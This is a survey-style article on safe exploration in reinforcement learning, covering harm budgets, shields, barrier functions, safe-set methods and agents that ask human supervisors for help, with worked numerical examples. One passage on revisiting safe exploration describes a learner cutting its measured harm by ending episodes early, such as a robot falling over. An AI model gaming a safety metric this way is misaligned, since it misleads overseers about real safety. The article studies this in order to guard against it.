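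- If the predicted cost is over the budget, it looks for a direction that neither raises the predicted cost nor lowers the predicted reward.
- If recent experience has cost too much overall, it reduces the maximum shift.

It also uses several estimates of cost, and on some tasks it discards the lowest ones.

On simulated walking robots with a speed limit, COX-Q kept the harm recorded in its training data near or below the budget of 5 per 1,000 steps, while other methods exceeded it on at least one robot. This improves on methods that are safe only after training.

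The driving results are less reassuring. In three scenarios, a simulated car had to overtake on a motorway or turn left at one of two kinds of junction without traffic lights. Each collision counted as 10 against a budget of 0.01 per trip, which allowed about one collision in 1,000 trips. The table combines the results of 2,000 test trips in each scenario. Unsafe events include leaving the road as well as collisions.

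| Method | Unsafe events in training | Collisions in 6,000 test trips | Test trips that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stooke and colleagues' method | 14,179 | 709 | 0 |
| CAL, which estimates costs cautiously | 3,958 | 245 | 19 |
| ORAC, which explores without a cost limit | 10,641 | 143 | 985 |
| COX-Q | 4,582 | 132 | 5 |

COX-Q had less than half as many unsafe events in training as ORAC, and its final policy had the fewest collisions. But CAL had fewer unsafe events in training than COX-Q in all three scenarios, and COX-Q's final policy still collided about 22 times per 1,000 trips, far above the budget. Li and colleagues expected the car to stay over such a small budget during training, so they turned off the rule that reduces the maximum shift because it would have stopped exploration. They trained each method only once, so small differences between methods are weak evidence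 that one is better.

### Learning what is costly

A learner that starts with no knowledge of what causes harm has to cause some before it can predict it. Ray and colleagues say that standard algorithms with no memory of old data "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them."

Memory helps but doesn't remove the problem. COX-Q also went over its budget early in training on tasks where a robot had to navigate around hazards. The robot rarely touched a hazard, so the learner at first had little evidence of the harm and underestimated it. Li and colleagues conclude that these poor estimates were the main obstacle on such tasks, more than the way the robot explored.

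A model of the world can supply some of the missing knowledge. *SafeDreamer* (2023) reports that an agent with a learned world model behaved safely from the start of training. The model's training data must still include evidence of the hazards.

### Averages, tails and single steps

A budget of 0.01 accidents per episode allows 100 accidents in 10,000 episodes, though it sounds strict. Because it limits only the average, it also doesn't distinguish many small harms from one large one. Suppose one robot arm breaks a single tumbler in every episode. Another breaks none in 99 episodes out of 100, but in the other it pulls down a shelf and breaks 100. Both break an average of one tumbler per episode.

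*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes several stricter kinds of limit. The table applies these limits, and a limit on the worst tail, to the two arms.

| Type of constraint | Example | Steady arm | Shelf-breaking arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | At most 1 per episode | Passes | Passes |
| Chance of a bad episode | At most a 0.5% chance of more than 10 breakages | Passes | Fails, with a 1% chance |
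| Average of the worst tail | At most 5 per episode in the worst 5% of episodes | Passes | Fails, with an average of 20 |
| Total in every episode | Never more than 10 | Passes | Fails |
| Every step | Never more than 1 at a time | Passes | Fails |

The limit on the chance of a bad episode doesn't account for severity, so breaking 11 tumblers counts the same as breaking 10,000. The tail average reflects severity, but a very rare accident can have little effect on it. If the shelf fell in only one episode in 10,000, the average over the worst 5% would be 0.2, and the arm would pass. A tail average is also harder to estimate, because only five of every 100 episodes are in the worst 5%.

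To enforce a limit on total harm in every episode, the agent's decisions must depend on how much of its allowance is left. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) adds the remaining allowance to the agent's state. Its method, Simmer, had a much lower cost rate during training on Safety Gym tasks than Stooke and colleagues' method.

A budget for average harm limits the chance of an accident. If every accident counts as at least 1 unit of harm, the probability of having any accident in an episode is at most the expected harm for that episode. But small chances add up over many episodes, as they do over many steps.

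The type of constraint also affects what researchers have been able to prove. Wachi and colleagues list 18 algorithms that learn by acting under an average budget, and only one has a theoretical guarantee of safety during training. Seven of the eight algorithms they list for a fixed limit at every step have such a guarantee. These guarantees need extra knowledge or assumptions, which the next section covers.

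### Harm that the cost leaves out

A budget limits only the harms the designer has counted. If the arm's budget counts only broken tumblers, the arm can crack a tumbler or bruise a technician's hand without using any of it. In Safety Gym's easier goal-reaching tasks, the room contains a vase, but hitting it isn't counted as harm, so a robot can knock it over and still get a perfect safety score.

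A learner can also reduce its measured harm without becoming safer. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) warns that an agent may learn to end its episodes early, since a short episode has less time to accumulate harm. A walking robot could do this by falling over. Measuring harm per step as well as per episode would reveal this behavior.

Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. They reply that a program can learn costs as well as rewards from human judgements, and that a cost is more likely than a reward to carry over between tasks. For instance, a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building. This is a good reason to keep costs separate from rewards, but separating them doesn't help with a harm that nobody thought to include.

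### When a budget is the right tool

A budget works best for harm that happens often, because the learner sets the penalty by measuring how much harm occurs. In Safety Gym, the simpler robots completed 30 episodes between updates. At 25 unsafe steps per episode, each batch of 30 would contain about 750 unsafe steps, enough to tell whether a policy is over its budget. If the budget were 0.01 accidents per episode, a policy exactly on budget would have no accidents in 74% of batches, and the penalty would fall after each of them. A batch with a single accident would have a measured rate more than three times the budget.

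The harm must also be easy to measure and possible to repair. Broken tumblers, wear on a gripper and brief violations of a cautious speed limit meet all these conditions. The owner can base the budget on the cost of repairs. At 20 breakages per 1,000 attempts, the arm would break 400 tumblers over the 20,000 attempts it was expected to need. Since the arm may exceed this rate early on, the owner should also count the total breakages and stop the arm when they reach 400.

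A harm budget is unsuitable for irreversible errors. Blinding even one technician is unacceptable, and the learner could discover how bad such an injury is only by causing one. A robot arm can have a budget for broken tumblers, while a cage protects people by cutting the power whenever someone opens the door.

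## Keeping every action within what is known to be safe

The cage protects people however bad the arm's policy is, because it only has to respond to an open door. Most dangers leave less time to react. A car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, so checking only one moment ahead would be too late. To rule out a harm altogether, a designer has to identify and block every action that would leave no way to stay safe.

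### Shields

A *shield* is a program that checks every action a learner chooses and replaces any that could lead to breaking a formal rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the shield before learning starts, using the rule and a rough model of the environment that lists the states that might follow each action, without their probabilities.

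The calculation starts with the set of all states that satisfy the rule. It repeatedly removes any state in which every available action might lead outside the set, until there are no such states left. The shield then allows an action only if every state that might follow is in the remaining set.

Imagine a robot on a grid of nine squares, with rows ABC, DEF and GHI. Square C contains an open stairwell. Square B is icy, and a robot there may slide into C whatever move it tries. The calculation goes as follows:

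1. The rule forbids C, so C goes.
2. Every move from B might end in C, so B goes too.
3. Every remaining square has a move that avoids both, so the calculation stops.

The shield blocks three moves: right from A, up from E and up from F. The learner may do anything else. A rule that only forbade entering C would have let the robot into B, where no move is sure to save it.

Alshiekh and colleagues also describe a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, users draw off up to 1 litre a second, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. The shield won't open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds could add 6 litres. It won't close the valve below 4 litres, because users could draw 3 litres before it can open again. Nobody had to work out these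 limits by hand, and computing the shield took less than a second.

In the grid experiments, only the learners without a shield broke the rules. The shielded learners also tended to learn faster, partly because they learned from each blocked choice as well. In a simulated driving task, the shielded car never hit a wall, while the car without a shield was still hitting walls at the end of training. These tasks were small and the grid models were exact, so the results show what a shield can do when its model is right.

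The shield must stay in place after training, because a learner that has never experienced the consequences of a forbidden action may still choose it. Alshiekh and colleagues note that even penalising the learner for blocked choices doesn't guarantee that it will avoid them.

A wrong model is more dangerous, because in this construction an event that the model rules out counts as a win for the shield, which then permits every action from that point on. If a faulty valve let in 3 litres in one second and the sensor showed it, the shield would stop protecting the tank while the tank was in danger. Such an event proves that the model is wrong, so an engineer should make it trigger an alarm and a shutdown.

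### Control barrier functions

For machines that move continuously, engineers often use a *control barrier function*. This is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The machine may take only actions that satisfy

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × h(present state)

where α is a number between 0 and 1. The safety margin can therefore shrink by at most a fraction α at each step, so it never falls below zero.

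Let h be the distance between the arm's gripper and the wall of its cage, and let α = 0.2. At 50 centimetres, the gripper may move at most 10 centimetres closer in the next step. At 40 it may move 8, and at 5 only 1. If the learner chooses a faster approach, a filter replaces that movement with the most similar one that satisfies the condition.

Distance alone works only for a machine that can stop at once. A car travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. If the obstacle is 8 metres away, the distance is still positive but a crash is certain. The function should therefore subtract the stopping distance:

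h = distance − speed² / (2 × braking rate)

For this car h is −2, so a filter using this function would have made it slow down earlier.

Shields and barrier functions require a definition of safety and a model of what each action can do, including the limits of the brakes and motors. The model can be crude if it errs on the side of caution, but then the shield or barrier function blocks many useful actions. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, say that filters with hand-designed constraints are usually too restrictive for this reason. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main drawback of shields, but think it is unavoidable whenever the safety of an action depends on the state.

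Pairing a learner with a separate checker remains popular. Cai, Zhang and Wang's *Provably Safe Offline-to-Online RL* lets a learner pursue reward without restriction while a "guardian" keeps the actions the machine carries out within the rules.

### Growing a safe set from tests

If nobody can write down which actions are safe, an agent can sometimes find out by starting from one known to be safe and carefully trying actions gradually further from it. The best-known method is SafeOpt. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced it for choosing the settings of a device or treatment. One application was electrical stimulation of the spinal cord to help injured patients recover, where the wrong pattern could cause pain.

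Each setting has an unknown score, and every setting that the algorithm tests must score at least a threshold h. The user supplies at least one setting known to be safe, and a smoothness constant L, the most that the score can change per unit of distance between settings. After each test, a statistical model called a Gaussian process gives every setting a range that very probably contains its true score. If ℓ(x) is the bottom of the range for a setting x in the safe set, another setting x′ joins the set when

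ℓ(x) − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h

Suppose a setting is safe if it scores at least 0.5, and the score changes by at most 2 per unit of distance between settings. If a tested setting scores at least 0.8, the score can fall by 0.3 before reaching the threshold, so every setting within 0.3/2 = 0.15 is safe. If a test at the edge of this region then gives a score of at least 0.7, every setting within 0.1 of that edge is also safe. The known safe region now extends 0.25 from the first setting in that direction.

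Of the settings that might be the best and those that might enlarge the safe set, SafeOpt tests the one whose value is most uncertain. Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, it tests only safe settings and eventually comes as close as the user likes to the best setting it can safely reach.

That setting may be much worse than the best one overall. On a dial, for example, settings up to 0.6 might be safe, settings between 0.6 and 0.7 unsafe, and the best setting 0.8. The setting 0.65 is unsafe, so it scores below the safety threshold of 0.5. Since the score changes by at most 2 per unit, the setting 0.5 must score less than 0.8. Testing it can therefore show only that settings less than 0.15 away are safe, which excludes 0.65. The same holds for every safe setting below the gap, because the closer a setting is to the gap, the smaller its margin above the threshold must be. No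 number of tests within the safe set can therefore extend it across the gap.

With two dials, the algorithm might find a safe path around the unsafe region. If no such path exists, someone has to supply a safe starting point on the other side. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) similarly limits its goal to finding the best setting within the largest safe set reachable from the start.

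The smoothness constant is hard to choose. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) notes that a constant large enough for the worst case typically prevents the safe set from growing. In the example above, raising the constant from 2 to 20 would reduce the safe distance from 0.15 to 0.015. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) points out that some popular variants don't use the constant to compute the safe set. An early one, in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), tunes the controller of a small four-rotor aircraft and treats a setting as safe if, according to the statistical model, it is very likely to score above the threshold. Such variants are easier to use, but their safety depends entirely on the model.

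### A cautious policy as a fallback

SafeOpt tests one setting at a time, and a test doesn't change what the agent can do next. Wendl and colleagues designed their method, SOOPER, for tasks where each action does change what the agent can do next, as in most of the tasks a robot learns. The agent starts with a cautious *fallback policy*, obtained from records or a simulator, instead of a safe setting.

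Each episode has a cost budget d. Let C be the discounted cost so far, and let Q(s,a) be a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes action a now and the fallback takes over straight afterwards. At step t, the agent carries out the learner's action if

C + γᵗ × Q(s,a) < d

and otherwise acts as the fallback would. If an action passes this test, the fallback can take over at the next step and still keep the expected total within the budget. The agent repeats the test at every step, so it always has a way to finish safely.

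The estimate is pessimistic because each predicted cost includes a penalty for uncertainty in the agent's world model. Suppose the budget is 5, the cost so far is 2, and there is no discounting. If the model predicts a future cost of 1.5 for an unfamiliar action and the penalty adds 2, the total is 5.5, which is over budget, so the fallback acts instead. Once more experience has cut the penalty to 0.5, the total is 4 and the agent may try the action. The agent can therefore try more actions as its model improves.

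The learner trains inside the world model, where mistakes do no damage. An imagined attempt ends as soon as the policy picks an action that would trigger the fallback. The learner then receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the fallback would have earned from that point. If the fallback would earn 40 and a route that never triggers it earns 60, training favors that route. The learner also gets a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, so that it collects data that will let it take more actions without triggering the fallback.

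When Wendl and colleagues removed this ending from two simulated tasks, the agent's costs stayed high because its training didn't discourage it from triggering the fallback. With the ending in place, the agent used the fallback less and less.

They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The proof assumes that

- random disturbances are independent and follow a normal distribution with a fixed spread
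- the next state, the reward and the cost all change smoothly, with known constants
- the environment's behaviour has a known limit on its mathematical complexity
- the true behaviour of the environment lies within the model's stated uncertainty everywhere
- the fallback stays within the budget under every model that fits the agent's initial knowledge.

The guarantee covers *expected* cost, so a single episode can still go over the budget. Wendl and colleagues leave limits on particular dangerous states and learning without resets to future work.

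In five simulated tasks, the researchers trained the fallback with slightly wrong physics, then let the agent learn with the correct physics. SOOPER kept its average cost within the limit throughout training on all five tasks and earned at least as much reward as any competing method that stayed within the limit. It also stayed within the limit when the researchers disturbed its actions by up to a quarter of their maximum size, a kind of disturbance the proof doesn't cover.

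SOOPER also learned on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres and whose controls updated 60 times a second. The fallback came from a simulator. By the end, SOOPER earned roughly twice the fallback's reward, and it stayed within the safety limit throughout. It also improved safely on a fallback learned from 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes of driving.

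This is good evidence that the method can work on a fast physical machine, but little evidence about rare failures. Each experiment had five runs, and five runs without a violation are compatible with a violation rate as high as 45%. The penalty for hitting a tyre also depended on the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch added little to the total penalty allowed.

### Mapping the whole safe zone

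Yang and colleagues propose *safe equilibrium exploration*, which aims for safety at every single step instead of on average. Their model lists every next state that might follow each action, as a shield's model does. The agent repeats two steps:

1. It computes the largest zone of states and actions from which it can stay safe whichever of the listed outcomes occur.
2. It explores this zone fully, then uses a smoothness constant to rule out some of the listed outcomes beyond the edge.

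Shorter lists allow a larger zone, which provides more data, which shortens the lists further. The process stops at an *equilibrium*, when neither the zone nor the lists can change. Yang and colleagues prove that the zone couldn't grow without some assumption of continuity, because data from inside it would give no information about what lies outside.

The method was tested on a simulated object that moves along a line and must keep its position and speed within limits. The true smoothness constant was 1.73. The table shows how much of the largest possible safe zone the agent found when given different values for this constant.

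| Constant given to the agent | Rounds before it stopped | Share of the safe zone found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

When the constant was overestimated by 16%, the agent found almost none of the zone. Its starting knowledge mattered just as much. In the runs above, the agent began with an exact model of a small region around the resting point, and when Yang and colleagues halved the radius of that region, it found only 0.44% of the zone. The agent found 52% of the zone for a simulated pendulum and 96% for a simulated unicycle, without leaving the safe states.

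When nobody knows the true constant, Yang and colleagues suggest starting with an overestimate and lowering it until the method finds a reasonable solution, but never going below the true value. An engineer following this advice would stop when exploration starts to work, but the estimate might already be below the true value by then, without any sign of it. In this task, the estimate had to be between 1.73 and 2.00 to be both safe and useful.

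Like SafeOpt, the method will probably miss any safe zone that doesn't connect to its starting zone. It also becomes slow on large problems, because its computing time can grow with the cube of the number of state-action pairs.

### Learning only from a safe policy's actions

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) avoids unsafe exploration by not letting the learner choose any actions during training. A behaviour policy that supposedly never leaves the safe set collects all the data. This policy needn't be good at the task, but it has to vary its actions enough for the learner to find a better policy. An engineer can write such a policy by hand or train one on records that contain no unsafe states.

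The learner then estimates the value of each action much as in offline reinforcement learning. In place of the highest value in the next state s′, it uses

λ × ln Σ b(a′|s′) × exp(Q(s′,a′)/λ)

where b(a′|s′) is the behaviour policy's probability of taking action a′, and λ sets how far the learner may depart from that policy. Like the offline methods that stay close to the behaviour policy, this gives little weight to actions that the policy hardly ever takes.

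Suppose there are two actions, a safe one with a value of 2 and an unsafe one that the behaviour policy b never takes. The learner has no data on the unsafe action and wrongly values it at 4. The method needs every action to have a positive probability, so Lim and colleagues mix a little uniform randomness into b for the calculation. With 2% mixed in, the unsafe action gets a probability of 1%. For λ = 1, the formula then gives the state a value of 2.06, whereas the ordinary maximum would give 4.

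Training was perfectly safe, but the resulting policy chooses each action with probability proportional to b(a|s) × exp(Q(s,a)/λ). In this example, it takes the unsafe action 7% of the time.

Lim and colleagues tested the method on two tasks, crossing a small frozen lake with holes and balancing a pole on a cart. On the lake, it learned faster and more consistently than ordinary Q-learning from the same behaviour policy. It reached the top score in the simpler versions of the pole task and kept the pole closer to upright than competing methods with the same score. It did poorly when the cart's force was continuous and the behaviour policy had to come from records.

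A behaviour policy trained on safe records can still visit unsafe states, so the method uses such a policy only to restrict learning and doesn't let it act. In practice, the method also allows for a small probability of unsafe states. It suits tasks for which a safe, varied controller already exists. The final policy still needs a shield or a fallback the first time it acts.

### What the guarantees depend on

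The guarantees for SafeOpt and SOOPER hold with probability 1 − δ if their assumptions are true. δ accounts for bad luck in the data but not for mistakes in the assumptions. If an engineer chooses δ = 0.05 but is only 80% sure of the assumptions, the proof justifies only about 76% confidence in safety. The engineer should therefore spend at least as much effort checking the assumptions as choosing δ.

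The uncertainty estimates have to be wide enough. Sui and colleagues' proof sets the width of each range at √β standard deviations either side of the prediction, where

β = 2B + 300 × γ × ln³(t/δ)

B limits how complex the score function can be, and γ measures how much t tests could reveal about it. With B = 1, γ = 5, t = 100 and δ = 0.05, the range extends about 810 standard deviations on either side. Ranges that wide would certify almost nothing, so expanding the safe set requires narrower ones, which the proof doesn't cover. SOOPER's experiments measure uncertainty by the disagreement between several neural networks. Singh's audit of a walking robot's world model found that such disagreement can badly understate the model's errors.

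An operator can check the model's predicted ranges by recording each one before the agent acts and counting how many outcomes fall outside them. If the ranges should contain 95% of outcomes, about 50 in 1,000 should fall outside. If 200 do, the agent should stop expanding its safe set until someone has corrected the model. The check covers only places the agent has visited, so the most informative results come from the newest part of the safe set.

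The smoothness assumption often fails where objects touch or break. A robot arm can gradually loosen its grip on a glass with no visible effect until the glass suddenly slips. The constant is too low if two tests have scores that differ by more than it allows and noise can't explain the difference. With a constant of 2, the scores of two settings that are 0.1 apart can differ by at most 0.2. If they differ by 0.35 and noise isn't the cause, every setting that the agent approved using that constant is in doubt. Finding no such pair doesn't prove that the constant is right, because the score may change fastest where nobody has tested.

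The starting policy may be less safe than its designers believe. A fallback that stops a vehicle safely in a simulator can fail on a wet floor or with worn brakes. It may also fail from the awkward states in which an exploring agent hands over control, even if it works well from the usual starting position. Operators should test the fallback alone from such states, as far as they safely can. By the 3/n rule, 300 runs without a failure give 95% confidence that the fallback fails less than about 1% of the time.

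Each time the agent switches to the fallback during learning, the operator can compare the cost that follows with the pessimistic estimate made beforehand. If the cost is often higher, the estimate isn't pessimistic enough. The switches should also become rarer as the agent learns, so a sudden increase suggests that the machine or its surroundings have changed.

As with a harm budget, none of these checks would reveal a harm that the designer left out. The hot-water tank's shield, for example, does not check for water hot enough to scald someone. An operator can look for such gaps by keeping a separate log of injuries, repairs and complaints, and comparing it with the costs and violations the system records. Even one injury with a recorded cost of zero shows that the definition is incomplete.

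## Asking a supervisor when the situation is unfamiliar

Shields and safe sets protect only against harms that somebody has defined. An experienced operator can often spot a danger that nobody wrote down, such as a puddle under the robot arm's power cable. But few people can watch every step of a long training run, so the agent has to decide when to ask for help.

### A model of asking for help

Plaut and colleagues proposed a mathematical model of this decision in 2024. At each step, the agent observes its situation, described by n numbers, and either chooses an action itself or asks a supervisor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, but the agent never sees that chance. This is realistic, because a driver who runs a red light and survives doesn't learn how likely a crash was. The agent therefore learns only from the supervisor's answers.

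An agent in the real world hardly ever meets exactly the same situation twice, so advice about one situation has to be useful in others. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call *local generalisation*:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

Here μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the agent takes action a in situation x, m(x) is the supervisor's action in that situation, and L is a constant. Suppose L is 0.01 per centimetre, and the operator has shown the arm how to grip a tumbler 8 centimetres wide. Using that grip on a tumbler 8.5 centimetres wide then adds at most 0.005 to the risk.

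Whether this assumption holds depends on how the numbers describe the situation. A 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray usually carries about the same cancer risk as a 3.1-millimetre spot. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimetres, the assumption would fail for a description that gave only the size, but it could hold for one that placed the two spots far apart. The agent must be able to measure how close a new situation is to earlier ones, but it doesn't need to know the description or L.

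### Why asking isn't always enough

Even with this assumption, asking can fail. Plaut and colleagues prove that in some worlds, an agent that asks on an ever smaller share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe if it runs long enough, although its supervisor never would.

The proof divides a line of possible situations into equal sections. In each section, a coin flip decides which of two actions is safe, so an answer about one section doesn't help in the next. The other action carries a small risk, which is zero at the edges of the section and highest in the middle because local generalisation rules out sudden jumps.

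Suppose the line has length 1 and 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the run lasts a million steps. The wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. Its chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000, while the supervisor always survives.

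With only 1,000 sections, the agent could ask about every one. With a million, the wrong action would be so close to safe that an agent could always take it and still have at least a 61% chance of surviving. But as long as the agent asks on a shrinking share of steps, there is some number of sections in between at which the agent fails.

### When asking works

The proof assumes a supervisor whose choices follow no pattern, but real supervisors are more predictable. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the supervisor's, and that this class has a finite *VC dimension*, which is the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. For example, the class of rules "brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance" has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule brakes at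 20 metres but not at 10. In the earlier example of 10,000 sections, the class must allow every combination of answers, so its VC dimension is 10,000.

A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are spread out rather than concentrated on a few special ones. If an adversary could choose every situation, the class would need a finite *Littlestone dimension*. This is the number of mistakes the adversary could force on the best learner if the learner were told the right answer after each one. The braking rules have an infinite Littlestone dimension, because the adversary can always choose a distance between those for which the learner knows the answer.

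In 2025, Plaut and colleagues published a version of their algorithm that works as follows:

1. Every policy in the class starts with the same weight. At each step the policies vote, and the agent picks an action with a probability equal to that action's share of the vote.
2. The agent looks for an earlier unfamiliar situation, within a distance ε of the present one, in which the supervisor chose that same action. If there is none, it asks the supervisor and does what they do.
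3. On a small, random share of steps, the agent also asks in order to test the policies. It multiplies the weight of each policy that gave the wrong answer by 0.37.

The words "that same action" matter because, if the vote favours releasing a glass, it is no reassurance that the operator once held on to one at the same height.

The voting limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits the added risk of each mistake to L × ε. A smaller ε makes the agent safer but requires it to ask the supervisor more often.

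### How many questions it takes

Regret here is roughly the agent's extra risk of catastrophe compared with its supervisor's. For a run of T steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the 2024 paper bounds the regret by T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions by T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The 2025 bounds are T^(−1/(2n+2)) and T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table gives the results for a million steps.

| Numbers that describe the situation | Version | Questions | Regret |
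|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2024 | 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 2025 | 32,000 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 2024 | 720,000 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 2025 | 530,000 | 0.53 |

With ten numbers, the agent asks the supervisor for help on more than half of its steps, and the bound still allows a large extra risk. Including the logarithm that the table leaves out would multiply the regret by about 14. The bound would then exceed 1 and guarantee nothing. Reducing the regret to 0.01 would take 10⁴² steps under the 2024 formula.

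The agent has to ask so many questions because it can meet so many different situations. If it needs an example at every tenth of each dimension along which situations vary, ten examples are enough for one dimension, but ten dimensions need ten billion. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of recordings at the start, so that it doesn't have to ask about everything. This could save the supervisor a lot of work, since at 10 seconds per answer, 100,000 questions take 278 hours and 720,000 take 2,000 hours.

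Other recent theory also finds that caution has drawbacks. In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026), a learner may decline to answer when an adversary might have planted the question. For any α between 0 and 1, some sequence of T questions forces it to make either about T^α mistakes or about T^(1−α) needless refusals. With a million questions and α = ½, that is about a thousand mistakes or a thousand needless refusals. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (2026) includes a variant in which the learner doesn't find out the right answer after declining, as when a robot's operator fixes a problem out of its sight.

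### Earning reward as well as staying safe

An agent that only avoids catastrophe might do nothing useful. The 2025 paper therefore adds a reward and lets actions have permanent effects, with no resets and an unlimited number of states. It compares the agent's total reward with what the supervisor would have earned in a separate run from the same starting state. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent that takes the wrong door therefore falls further behind the supervisor with every step it spends in hell.

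The same algorithm works without any changes. Plaut and colleagues split the lost reward into two parts:

- the loss from being in worse states than the supervisor would have reached
- the loss from choosing worse actions in the states where the agent actually is.

The proof bounds the first part by showing that the agent's likely states stay close to the supervisor's. If each step can earn at most 1 and the regret for avoiding catastrophe is at most R, the agent loses at most (T + 1) × R in total reward over T steps. With T at a million and R at 0.03, that is about 30,000 of a possible million points. The loss per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both shrink towards zero as the planned run gets longer.

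This result is important in principle because it shows that an agent can become both competent and nearly independent in a world with irreversible mistakes. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It has to measure distances between situations perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has one. It also needs access to the full state and the right class of policies, and it requires a lot of computation.

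### Bayesian agents that ask

A Bayesian agent can use its beliefs about the world to decide when to ask, so it doesn't need a measure of distance. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the agent a finite list of hypotheses, all equally likely at first. Each describes both how the world works and how the supervisor behaves, and one of them must be true. The supervisor must never enter a *trap*, a state that permanently lowers the reward the agent can earn. In every state, the supervisor must also have some minimum probability of taking an action that is best in the long run.

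The agent can then treat the supervisor's habits as evidence of what is safe. It picks a hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its belief in it, and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the supervisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If not, it lets the supervisor act. Suppose the arm wants to slide a glass along a shelf, but under one hypothesis the shelf is loose and the operator never slides anything on it. The arm then lets the operator act. If the operator slides a glass along the shelf, that hypothesis is false and no longer prevents the arm from doing the same.

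Kosoy's agent can do much better than its supervisor, approaching the best possible reward even if the supervisor takes the best action only 1% of the time. For an agent that plans about a million steps ahead, the main terms in Kosoy's bounds give an average regret of about 0.03 and about 32 handovers to the supervisor. But both bounds grow with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. A list of 100 hypotheses makes them 1,000 times larger, and the regret bound then guarantees nothing for an agent planning that far ahead.

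Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list of possible worlds. Their agent ranks these by probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a share β of its belief. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut over a bridge or go by road:

| Possible world | Belief | Value of the bridge | Value of the road |
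|---|---|---|---|
| Strong bridge | 60% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Slow bridge | 37% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Rotten bridge | 3% | 0 | 0.6 |

With β = 0.95, the agent considers only the first two worlds and takes the bridge, whose worst case is 0.8. With β = 0.98, it also considers the third and takes the road.

To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one possible world and one possible supervisor from its beliefs and calculates how well that supervisor would do in that world. It hands control to the supervisor if that result beats its own worst case by more than a random margin, or if its own worst case is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its supervisor and that its probability of asking goes to zero.

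Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For every such event E, the agent considers a world that is identical to the true one until E happens, after which the reward is zero forever. No evidence can rule this world out before E happens. If β is high enough, the agent therefore always includes it in the worst case, and either avoids causing E or asks. With probability at least

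1 − (1 − β)/(c × w)

the agent is never the first to cause E, although the supervisor may be. Here w is the agent's initial belief in the true world, and c is its belief in the version with the penalty for E, divided by w. With w = 0.01 and c = 0.1, a 95% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.99995.

The designers don't need to know what E is, which removes the main weakness of shields and harm budgets. But the theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so a medical agent this cautious would probably never be the first to try a new cure.

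The three approaches need different things at the start:

| Method | What the agent needs | What the supervisor must be like | How well the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | A class of policies that includes the supervisor's, and a perfect measure of distance | Consistent, but not necessarily optimal | Almost as well as the supervisor |
| Kosoy | A finite list that includes the truth | Never enters a trap, and sometimes takes the best action | Close to the best possible |
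| Cohen and Hutter | Some belief in the true world and the true supervisor | Trusted not to cause the disaster | Eventually at least as well as the supervisor |

A short list of possible environments would rarely include the real one. Cohen and Hutter's list can include every world a computer could simulate, but then nobody can calculate the agent's beliefs in practice. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a simpler Bayesian agent that treats novelty as bad in itself. Unlike the earlier work it builds on, the paper gives a bound on how fast the agent's performance approaches that of its supervisors.

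### An early experiment with people

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested human supervision on three Atari games. A person watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent chose a disastrous action, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. A program called the Blocker then learned to imitate these interventions and took over the supervision when the game returned to full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

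The researchers defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in *Pong* and as shooting one's own barriers in *Space Invaders*. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, and the agents still learned to play well. Unsupervised agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The *Pong* Blocker also worked on other agents, including one the researchers had trained to seek out the catastrophe.

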